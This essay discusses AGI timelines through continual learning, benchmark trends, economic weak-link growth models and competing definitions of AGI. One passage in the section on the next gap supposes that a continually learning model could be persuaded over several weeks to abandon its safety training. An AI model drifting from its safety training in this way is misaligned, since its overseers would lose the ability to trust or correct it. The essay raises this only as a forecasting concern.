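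The cost of running the resulting model could also slow progress. The essay acknowledges that a model that learns while it works needs some training during use, which adds to the cost of serving private weights that Patel described. It therefore predicts that the first uses will be updates that a provider computes offline and shares among many users. Choi's Noeri has a further delay built in, because it sends every change to a person for approval.

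Researchers had also begun using AI models to do the editing. In November 2026 a team at the University of Illinois and five other American universities reported that a freely available model with 27 billion weights had improved itself. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received its own weights, a pool of graded practice problems in mathematics and a workspace for writing programs, with the usual training tools switched off. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Continual learning mostly means building on earlier gains, but every session began again from the original weights. The three smaller versions of the model either changed nothing or damaged themselves, and no other team had replicated the work.

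A group at MIT got a bigger effect by having a strong model edit a weak one. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. This gives some support to people who expect AI systems to help solve the problem themselves. It is less clear what could improve GPT-6 Astra in the same way, because the editor in this experiment was stronger than the model it edited.

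### Do capabilities improve together?

Solving continual learning would bring AGI quickly only if the other capabilities were ready or nearly ready. Khoja and Hiscott assume they will be because progress tends to be general, a claim one can check against test scores.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, its Capabilities Index. Averaging the scores would not work, since few models have taken all the same tests and 60 per cent on a hard one may be better than 90 on an easy one. Epoch borrows a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is then

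score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit the recorded scores. For example, on an invented scale, a model with capability 150 should score 73 per cent on a benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, and a model at 160 should score 88 per cent. On a harder benchmark, with difficulty 155 and the same slope, the two models should score 38 and 62 per cent.

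Epoch has found that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects. This is by far the strongest pattern in the data. A single number therefore predicts a model's scores rather well, which would not happen if capabilities developed separately. A weaker second pattern mostly separates Anthropic's models from the rest. They have tended to be better at acting as agents, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their general level would suggest. So companies can shift the balance between capabilities somewhat, but the capabilities mostly rise together.

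This is real support for the quick view, but it is easy to overstate. Nearly everything about AI models has improved over time, and any two things that improve over time will be correlated. Shoe size and vocabulary, for example, are correlated among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age, without any shared underlying skill. A better test is whether models of the same date and cost rank in the same order on different benchmarks, and on that test the second pattern matters more. The index also doesn't reflect capabilities that none of its benchmarks measure. For example, a model that can't learn over six months loses no points for it on a test that takes an afternoon.

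### A lag that closed

Progress on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids, is the best recent example of a weak capability catching up. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is new to the solver, so memorised knowledge is little help. People can solve them, but in May 2025 o3, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, scored 3.0 per cent.

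Khoja and Hiscott suspected that the models' low scores on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 came from poor perception, though at the time it was reasonable to think something was missing in their reasoning. They noted that models did much worse when an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, a change a person would hardly notice. On a separate test of visual reasoning, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the problems as text descriptions instead of pictures. Khoja and Hiscott therefore expected steady engineering to be enough to close the gap. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. That is the company's figure for its own model, but even a considerably lower score would mean that most of the gap had closed in 16 months without a new paradigm. An AGI forecast made in May 2025 from the slowest capability,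 with ARC-AGI-2 as the measure, would have been badly wrong.

Patel offers an explanation for why this gap closed while others remain open. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he asks why AI has improved so much more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through or a tax return was filed. He thinks that, as well as being easy to check, a task has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run a thousand attempts at once against exact copies of the same situation. A programming task fits in a container that can be copied, but an online shop will block a thousand automated customers, so developers have to build imitation shops and mail programs by hand. Patel acknowledges other causes, such as the shortage of good image and video data and the amount of context that video uses up.

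Grid puzzles are about as well suited to repeated practice as a task can be, because software can produce new ones without limit and check every answer. The closing of this lag therefore fits Patel's account as well as it fits Khoja and Hiscott's. The two accounts differ over work that nobody can copy and replay, such as six months with one client. Patel predicts slow progress on such work, and benchmarks can't be used to refute him, because a task that is hard to replay is also hard to turn into a benchmark. Pathways AI reports that models remain very uneven even within software engineering, where their judgement is in many areas below that of an intern, and that efforts to make reinforcement learning carry over to tasks without clear checks have had little success so far.

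### The next gap

Khoja and Hiscott's list of missing capabilities comes from testing current models, and some gaps show up only when others have closed. For example, nobody could tell that enlarging a puzzle confused models until they could reason well enough to solve the small version. The lack of continual learning may be hiding other problems. A model that never changes can't learn bad habits from a careless client, be persuaded over several weeks to abandon its safety training, or leave its owner unsure which of several learning systems made a mistake. Liu already expects the last of these to be a problem.

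How much a hidden problem delays AGI depends on whether people can work on it in advance. Suppose that continual learning will take three years to solve on average, and so will one further problem that nobody has noticed yet. If researchers happened to be working on both from the start, the last-component rule gives an expected wait of four and a half years. If they can't begin the second until they have solved the first, the expected wait is six years. Rosenberg's toolmakers could see that the drill was holding back the machine, but a forecast like Khoja's, with its 80 per cent by the end of 2030, has to allow for gaps that nobody can see yet, and there is no good way to count them.

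## The view that the weak links are in the economy, not in the machine

If Khoja's forecast is right, some company will have released a model that reasons, sees and remembers as well as a person by the end of 2028. The economist Charles Jones would still expect most of the effect on living standards to take decades, because growing food, building houses and looking after sick people all include tasks that a model can't do by thinking. On this view, the date that matters is when machines take over the last hard task, whatever the date of AGI.

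Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, supports this with the history of computing. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long.

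Jones and Tonetti report that information technology's share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0, although computers are everywhere. When an input and the others can't easily replace each other, making that input cheap lowers its share of income. This weakens Patel's argument that firms would already be paying trillions for models that could do their employees' work. If several suppliers make an ability abundant, customers may use it everywhere and still pay little. But this doesn't fully answer Patel, because he also observes that firms don't use the models much, whereas a firm in Jones and Tonetti's model switches to a machine as soon as it is cheaper.

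### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti's paper is still preliminary, and the figures here come from the March 2026 version. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, but people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task.

A firm automates a task at the moment when a machine costs the same as a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. A farmer who buys his first tractor in the year when it costs exactly as much as his farmhands is no better off that year. He gains later, because tractors improve faster than farmhands do. Jones and Tonetti put this in an equation:

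productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

Productivity growth here means growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by extra machines and workers. The baseline is the rate at which people get better at given tasks, plus general gains such as better products.

Official statistics for US private business from 1950 to 2023 put productivity growth at 1.2 per cent a year and capital's average share of income at 0.35, but they do not measure how fast people or machines improved at particular tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate this from output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, which grew by 2.3 per cent a year. This measure can grow because people get better at their tasks, or because automation leaves them fewer tasks, so that more people work on each. The second effect adds about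 x/(1 − σ) a year, where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They estimate x at 1.7 per cent, so with σ at 0.3 the effect is 2.4 per cent, slightly more than the whole 2.3. That leaves people's improvement at their tasks at about −0.1 per cent a year, and machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people to produce productivity growth of 1.2 per cent.

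This calculation assumes that the newly automated tasks had used at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people were still doing. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa, as with walking. If the newly automated tasks had used more labour than average, machines' true lead over people is larger than 3.6 points.

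The estimate of x is the weakest part. No statistical office records which tasks machines took over in which decade. Instead of hiring research assistants to work it out, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list for each sector at least 100 essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked it what percentage of each task machines were doing at intervals of about a decade. The simple average for private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

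With these numbers they ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth, because the tasks still done by people would have limited output even as machines produced plenty on the tasks they already did. Capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost nothing instead of 42 per cent, because what machines made would have been so abundant.

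The direction of this result is more believable than its size. At σ = 0.1 the loss is 57 per cent, and at σ = 0.5 it is 134 per cent, which means productivity would have fallen. If machines took over tasks at half the rate that Deep Research estimated, the lead of machines over people shrinks from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the loss in that case. *Past Automation and Future AI*, a Markus' Academy seminar summary from February 2026, put automation's share of past growth at "around half". So a good deal of the 87 per cent depends on a language model's judgement of how far firms had automated their work in each decade since 1950.

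### What free work is worth

Jones's best-known result is a limit on how much the economy gains if AI makes some tasks free. It is easiest to derive at σ = 0.5. Divide all tasks into those that AI will do for nothing, with output F, and the rest, with output R. Total output Y is then

1/Y = a/F + b/R

where a and b are fixed weights for how much each group matters. If markets are competitive, each group's share of income equals its share of the right-hand side. So if the first group earns a share s of all income, a/F equals s/Y and b/R equals (1 − s)/Y. Now let F grow without limit. The term a/F disappears, leaving 1/Y′ = (1 − s)/Y for the new output Y′, and therefore

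Y′/Y = 1/(1 − s)

The same thing happens to a worker who does a job in stages. If a stage that took a third of her time becomes instant, she finishes one and a half times as many jobs, and no further improvement to that stage can raise her output.

Software is about 2 per cent of US output, so if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti count cognitive work as half of the two thirds of output that goes to labour. Its share, s, is then one third, and making all of it free and unlimited would raise output by 50 per cent. For any σ below 1, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). At their preferred σ of 0.3, the gain from all cognitive work is a little under 19 per cent. If σ is 1 or more, the gain has no limit.

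The result also assumes that nothing else changes, so the people and machines that used to do the free work stand idle. In practice many would move to the remaining tasks. If all of them moved and were as productive there as the people already doing those tasks, the power would rise to 1/(1 − σ).

| σ | Free software (s = 2%), nobody moves | Free software, everybody moves | Free cognitive work (s = 1/3), nobody moves | Free cognitive work, everybody moves |
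|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 14% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 8% | 238% | 406% |

The truth probably lies between the two assumptions, since an accountant can learn to wire a house, but not quickly. Even the largest figures are for one-off gains. A doubling of output spread over 30 years would add only about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, though that would more than double today's rate.

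Because s is a share of income, not a count of tasks, it understates the importance of work that is cheap but hard to do without. It also leaves out anything new that people would do with free intelligence. Free software would surely be added to products that don't contain any now. Jones would answer that those products also need materials, staff and permission from regulators.

The evidence for a low σ is fairly good, at least for the past. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of many estimates that puts the ease with which firms swap capital for labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. These figures should be upper bounds on σ, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports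 a version in which cognitive work accounts for half of all inputs. Making that work free raises output by 19 per cent, as the formula predicts at σ = 0.2.

### Growing slowly, then quickly

AI may also speed up the research that improves machines, which then take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti add this loop to their model. Some output pays for research, new ideas make machines much better and people slightly better, and firms automate whatever has become cheaper to automate. Jones and Tonetti run the model forward with two sets of numbers, one that matches private business as a whole and one that matches the computer industry, where machines improved fastest.

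| | All sectors continue as private business has | All sectors behave like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income becomes infinite | not for many decades, if ever | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above what steady growth would have given. Jones gave slightly higher figures in a talk in May 2026, with growth of 13 per cent by 2040 in the fast case. Jones now calls that case "Moore's Law Everywhere". "Infinite" income means only that growth in the model keeps speeding up until the equations break down. A real economy would hit some other limit first.

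Jones and Tonetti also vary how automation ends. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if 3 per cent of tasks always need people, it settles at the rate at which people improve, which they set at 0.5 per cent a year. Their examples of work that will need people for at least several decades include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If past patterns continue, the growth paths for these endings are almost identical for the next 75 years. Growth statistics will therefore not help us judge whether the last tasks can be automated, and a modest growth rate in 2040 would be poor evidence against an eventual explosion.

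Whether growth explodes when human tasks dwindle without quite vanishing depends on a quantity they call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

Φ is (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or just under 1, for private business and about 2 for computing. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1, though in this case the steady rate is high, at 19 per cent a year after a very long time. If x were 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, Φ for private business would also be above 1. The long-run forecast therefore depends on a tenth of a percentage point in x, which came from Deep Research. The forecast for the next few decades is much safer, because growth speeds up slowly whenever Φ is close to 1.

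### One worker, four tasks

The same weak-link logic applies within a single job. Gans and Goldfarb's "O-Ring Automation" models a worker whose task qualities multiply together to determine her output. When some of her tasks are automated, she has more time for the rest, and they call the resulting gain the focus mechanism.

Suppose a worker has one unit of time and four tasks, the quality of each task equals the time she spends on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. She does best to split her time evenly, which gives an output of (1/4)⁴, or 1/256 of what perfect work would give. If a machine of quality q takes over one task, she can spend a third of her time on each of the others, and output is q × (1/3)³, or q/27. The machine raises output if q is above 27/256, or about 0.105. She was doing that task at 0.25, so a machine less than half as good as she was can still raise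 output.

The same calculation gives a higher bar for each further machine:

| Tasks that machines already do | Her quality on each remaining task | Quality at which the next machine helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

By the last row she spends all her time on one task, and only a perfect machine could match her output. A firm that also counted the savings on her wage would accept a worse machine. The example helps explain how mediocre AI can be useful early on while full automation of a job stays far away. A worker's last task is hard to automate partly because automating her other tasks has given her more time to do it well.

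Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once or none. If every machine in the example has a quality of 0.5, output is 0.4 per cent of perfect with no machines, 1.9 with one, 6.3 with two and 12.5 with three. If each machine costs two points of output, one machine loses money because it adds only about 1.5 points, but three together add about 12 points and cost six. An observer who tested only one machine would wrongly conclude that AI isn't ready for this job.

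The worker's pay can rise as well, because the task she still does now limits a much more valuable product. Jones gives the example of radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the many things radiologists do besides reading scans. Drivers for ride-hailing firms lack this protection, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job. The usual indices of each occupation's exposure to AI add up the risk to its tasks one at a time, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that they will overstate job losses.

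### Chains of neighbouring steps

A firm also has to decide where people should check AI's work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a fixed sequence of steps. In one example, a data scientist defines a question, finds the data, analyses it, writes a report and presents it. She could have an AI system do the middle three steps in one go and check only the report. The authors call such a run of steps an AI chain. It needs only one human check however long it is, but a mistake at any step can spoil the result, as in Kremer's model.

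Suppose a researcher needs 50 minutes to analyse the data herself and an hour to check either an analysis or a report by the AI system. The system does a sound analysis 80 per cent of the time, and it writes a good report from a sound analysis 90 per cent of the time. It starts again after each failure, and only her time counts. If she checks the analysis separately, she spends an average of 60/0.8 = 75 minutes on it, so she would do better to analyse the data herself. Checking the report then takes another 60/0.9, or 67 minutes, for a total of 117. But if the system does both steps and she checks only the report, it succeeds 72 per cent of the time and she spends an average of 60/0.72, or 83 minutes. She should therefore hand over the analysis, even though doing it herself takes less of her time when that step is considered alone.

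A chain can therefore include a weak capability, as long as it isn't too weak. A step the system can't do breaks one chain into two and adds a check if it falls in the middle of the sequence, but not if it falls at either end. Improvements in AI may also have little effect for a long time and then a sudden one, when a longer chain becomes worth using and the firm reorganises the work around it.

Demirer and colleagues compare this with records of how people use AI. They combine ratings of which tasks AI can do, Anthropic's data on what people use its models for, and practitioners' records of the order of steps in business processes. The steps people hand to AI are next to one another far more often than they would be by chance. People are more likely to use AI for a given kind of step in workflows where they also use it for the neighbouring steps. Among workflows where AI could do the same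 share of steps, people use it for fewer steps when the ones it could do are scattered.

These patterns fit the theory, but they could also arise because neighbouring steps tend to be similar. If a workflow's data is already digital, several adjacent steps may be easy for AI whether or not grouping them saves on checks. Comparing similar steps across workflows reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For most occupations, Demirer and colleagues also had to use a language model to order the tasks, though their results hold up when they change the prompt, and the ordering largely agrees with records of real work.

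### Objections to the growth forecast

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's growth model contains little that is specific to AI. He was responding to an earlier version of their paper, which forecast that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040. He accepts the model as an account of past automation and doesn't dispute that σ is low, but he doubts that the forecast will persuade people who expect fast AI progress.

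Coey's best objection is that the model doesn't let research shift toward bottlenecks. It has a single stock of ideas, which raises productivity on every task in a fixed pattern, whereas he expects strong incentives to aim research at the bottlenecks, as Rosenberg's toolmakers did. Weak-link logic supports him, because scarce tasks earn high returns, as Jones himself says. A low σ therefore makes a bottleneck more damaging but also raises the reward for removing it. Jones and Tonetti could reply that their historical data already cover some seventy years of people trying to remove bottlenecks, and that the tasks still left to people are the ones those efforts failed to automate.

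Coey also objects that the model can't represent AI improving itself, because it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. It also assumes that ideas will be produced as they were before AI, although AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Because the slow growth of human labour is the main constraint in the model, he suggests adding "digital workers", a third input that firms can build up through investment. This would help only on tasks that digital workers can do. The present model already lets a machine replace a person completely at any task where it is cheap enough, so the hard question is still which tasks those are. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

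He also suggests that people and machines may work on a task together, with the machine making the person better at it. This could matter a great deal for the slowest tasks. A nurse with a good AI adviser may look after more patients even if no machine can replace her, but in Jones and Tonetti's model she gets better only as fast as people improve.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disagrees with Jones mainly about pace. He expects economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest case. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, and McCluskey thinks AI began to learn in a general way about a decade ago, too recently to show up in them. He expects robots that match a typical person at general work around 2030. Machines would then be better than people at every task the economy needs for growth,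 including most of Jones's examples. McCluskey says Jones's model should produce the same forecast as his under these assumptions, so he disputes the model's inputs rather than its structure.

His evidence is much stronger for office work than for physical work. He relies on benchmarks of cognitive skill and on measurements by the research organisation METR, which show AI systems completing longer and longer tasks. He argues that the trend will carry over to robots, mainly on the basis of two robotics papers on dexterity. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held races for driverless vehicles in the 2000s.

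McCluskey also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is right within Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth explodes if machines do everything. But he expects energy to be the main limit after 2030, and σ would then determine how much an energy shortage holds back everything else. Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and the slowness of organisations and politics as possible limits. The model leaves out land and natural resources, so its explosive case probably overstates growth for reasons unrelated to AI.

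The March paper partly answers both critics on new ways of producing things. Jones and Tonetti count a new method, such as a satellite-guided tractor, as an improvement in how well a machine does an old task. When every task is essential, adding new ones could lower output, because each would be another weak link. They also tried a version in which people invent new products that need new tasks. It made many of the same predictions but was much more complicated, and they leave it for future work. The March version came out 18 days after Coey's post and still has a single stock of ideas, so his main objection stands.

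### Late benefits and early harm

Jones concludes that weak links delay the benefits of AI and may bring its dangers forward. Making nine links of a chain ten times stronger hardly improves the chain, but breaking one link makes it fail. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to output, since software is 2 per cent of it, but someone who wanted to do harm might be able to use the system to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. By Jones's reasoning, it would be a mistake to infer from modest growth figures that AI isn't yet dangerous. He thinks spending about $100 billion on safety, a third of one per cent of US output, is easy to justify.

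Attackers have weak links too, which limits the argument. Someone who steals a virus design still has to grow the virus and release it, and failing at any step stops the attack. Defenders can also add backups. Jones's asymmetry is most convincing for harm that takes few steps and that software can carry out alone, such as an attack on a payment system for which no bank has a backup.

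## Does AGI require every capability, or only most of them?

Jones can forecast growth without defining AGI because his model tracks tasks. Anyone who says that AGI has arrived, or that it can't arrive without continual learning, needs a definition that includes a rule for combining capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive both said AGI was here, while critics assessing the same AI model disagreed. The dispute is partly about what the model can do and partly about how to combine its capabilities.

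### Ten capabilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition, which Khoja's forecast uses. A system counts as AGI if it is at least as versatile and proficient at cognitive work as a well-educated adult. The list of capabilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard map of human cognitive abilities in psychology. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Ten broad abilities are worth ten points each, divided among narrower skills.

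| Capability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Narrower skills on which GPT-5 scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | None |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Working out an unstated rule from feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Holding sounds in mind |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | All of them |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding made-up answers |
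| Vision | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning a complex scene |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Sounds within words, rhythm, musical judgement |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of ten, including reaction time |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

In August 2026 the web page that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed totals for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. We can say only that a newer model scoring zero on long-term memory storage has a total of at most 90.

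The list of capabilities may leave out something a mind needs, because it is based on tests that reveal the abilities in which people differ. If all healthy adults did something about equally well, it would not show up as a separate ability, even if machines lacked it. The theory does include memory storage, but it may omit other necessary abilities.

### Replacing the average

Because the weights are equal, the total is an arithmetic mean, so a high score on one capability can offset a low score on another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and they advise developers to publish the whole profile along with the total.

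Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the rule instead. The replacement is the power mean that Jones used for a firm's inputs, applied to the ten capabilities as percentages of human level. Its exponent, here called p, sets how strict it is, from the arithmetic mean at 1, through the geometric mean at 0, to the harmonic mean at −1. Fourati doesn't choose one value. The final score is the average over every p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent and GPT-5 a score of 24. (Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

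If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero, and so is every stricter mean. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with 10⁻⁶. The main text applies this to scores from 0 to 100, while an appendix applies it to scores from 0 to 1. Only the appendix's version reproduces the published results, and it counts GPT-5's memory score of zero as one millionth of human level.

The geometric mean depends largely on the floor. On the published profile it is 39 per cent with a floor of one hundredth, 15 with one millionth and 8 with one billionth. No memory test could distinguish a millionth of human ability from a billionth, so these figures are weak evidence about GPT-5. Fourati's final score varies less, because when the profile contains a zero, the strict half of the range contributes almost nothing and nearly the whole score comes from the lenient half, between the geometric and arithmetic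 means. The score would be 36 per cent with a floor of one hundredth and 23 with one millionth, and it never falls below about 22, however small the floor.

The next table applies the rules to the published profiles and to two invented ones. All figures are percentages.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean, zeros kept | Geometric mean, floor of one millionth | Fourati's measure, same floor | Minimum |
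|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0.2 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30 | 60 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 30 |
| Perfect, except for a zero on memory storage | 90 | 0 | 25 | 38 | 0 |

The minimum rule doesn't distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5, so it is a poor measure of progress. Fourati gives much the same reason for using the harmonic mean rather than the minimum.

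The last two rows are harder to rank by intuition. The system that is perfect except that it has no memory scores far above a GPT-5 with a little memory on the arithmetic mean, but below it on every other rule in the table. Someone with a difficult question to settle this afternoon would want the first system, while someone who needed a system for six months of work might well prefer the second if notes could not replace memory.

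One of Fourati's two arguments for a strict rule is that people who are good at one kind of test tend to be good at others. This is true, but it doesn't show that a strength can't make up for a weakness. Psychologists usually calculate overall IQ by adding up subtest scores, which is the lenient rule.

The other argument is that the new scores match difficult benchmarks better, but the evidence for it is weak. GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to the 18 per cent that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured grid puzzles, and GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to the 6 per cent it scored on another hard reasoning test. These are only two matches, between percentages that measure different things. Poor long-term memory pulls GPT-5's score down, but ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test it, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95 per cent on the puzzles.

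The same choice of rule arises within each capability. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 seven points out of ten for reasoning by adding up its scores on five narrower skills, one of which is zero. Fourati shows that a weighted geometric mean of those five scores, again with a floor, gives 19 per cent instead of 70. Seven of GPT-5's ten capabilities include at least one narrower skill with a score of zero, so applying the minimum rule to the narrower skills would give it zero for all seven.

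### What a pass mark adds

The pass mark matters as much as the rule. Suppose n capabilities count equally, none can score above 100 per cent, and the average has to reach t, written as a fraction. A single weak capability can then fall no lower than

1 − n(1 − t)

Khoja's forecast uses ten capabilities and a pass mark of 95 per cent. With equal weights, a system can pass with 50 per cent on one capability if it has full marks on the other nine. If two fall short, they have to average at least 75 per cent. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, a system could pass with zero on one capability, which is why the amnesiac system in the example has 90 points.

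Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at 100. An average of capped scores reaches 100 only if every score does. Averaging and the minimum rule therefore agree on whether a system has reached AGI, and averaging affects only how close it seems before then.

This makes the definition stricter than its wording. A well-educated adult would not normally score 100. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests, which is well beyond a college degree. Under the minimum rule, many people with ordinary gaps in their abilities would not qualify as generally intelligent, so defenders of a softer rule can fairly ask why a machine should have to meet that standard.

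The gaps that a pass mark below 100 allows also depend on how finely the scheme divides cognitive ability. With twenty equal capabilities instead of ten, a system could average 95 per cent while lacking one entirely. In the present scheme, a system could pass with zero on five of the narrower skills worth one point each, such as reaction time.

### Most work, every occupation, every test

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This definition counts work rather than capabilities. A system can fall short at a large minority of jobs, but being far better than people at one job doesn't make up for falling short at another. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reads the definition as two conditions, breadth and autonomy, that must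 both hold. On this reading, a system must be highly autonomous, but it only has to do better than people at most work, not all of it.

AGI could arrive much earlier if it requires only most capabilities rather than all of them. In the earlier example of five components with an average wait of ten years each, getting all five took about 23 years, but the first three to arrive would take only about eight.

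The lenient rule may not help with continual learning, though, because this one weak link could spoil most jobs. A system without continual learning can meet the Charter's definition if the lack of it spoils only a third of paid work, but not if it spoils two thirds, as Patel would expect. The answer then depends on how many jobs need continual learning and how well notes can replace it.

The standard of "most economically valuable work" also leaves unclear which prices should determine value. At today's wages, a machine that did half of all paid work would meet the standard or come close. But work that machines do cheaply soon earns little, as information technology's falling share of income suggests. If value were recalculated as prices changed, it would keep shifting to whatever work people still did, and machines might never meet the standard.

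In a 2024 version of its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI also calls AGI "generally smarter than humans", which could mean smarter on the whole or smarter at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a different test, $100 billion in profit. This is the most lenient rule because profits from different products add up, so a single very successful product would be enough. They object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

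At the other extreme, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, asks when AI will be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is the minimum rule with a standard no human could meet, since nobody is an excellent lawyer, translator and actuary at once. In its June 2026 results, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

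The forecasting website Metaculus has had a question since 2020 on when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to show it is a machine, assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions across many subjects, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. The hardest test therefore sets the date, as in the last-component rule. A second question, on "weakly general" AI, has the same structure but easier tests, none of which needs a robot. In July 2026 the median forecasts were October 2032 for the first question and August 2028 for the second.

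To meet the requirement for the exam questions, the system must average 90 per cent over all 57 subjects and score at least 75 per cent on each one. With the average alone, it could pass despite scoring zero on five subjects. Requiring both is probably closer to what most people mean by general competence than requiring either alone.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He gave no definition, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

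Brockman did not name a rule either. The Next Web attributes the phrase about systems generally smarter than humans to him and also, wrongly, to the Charter. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). A few days later he said the AGI era was beginning whether one dated it from this model, the last one or the next, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He treats AGI as a matter of degree, with no single capability whose absence would rule it out.

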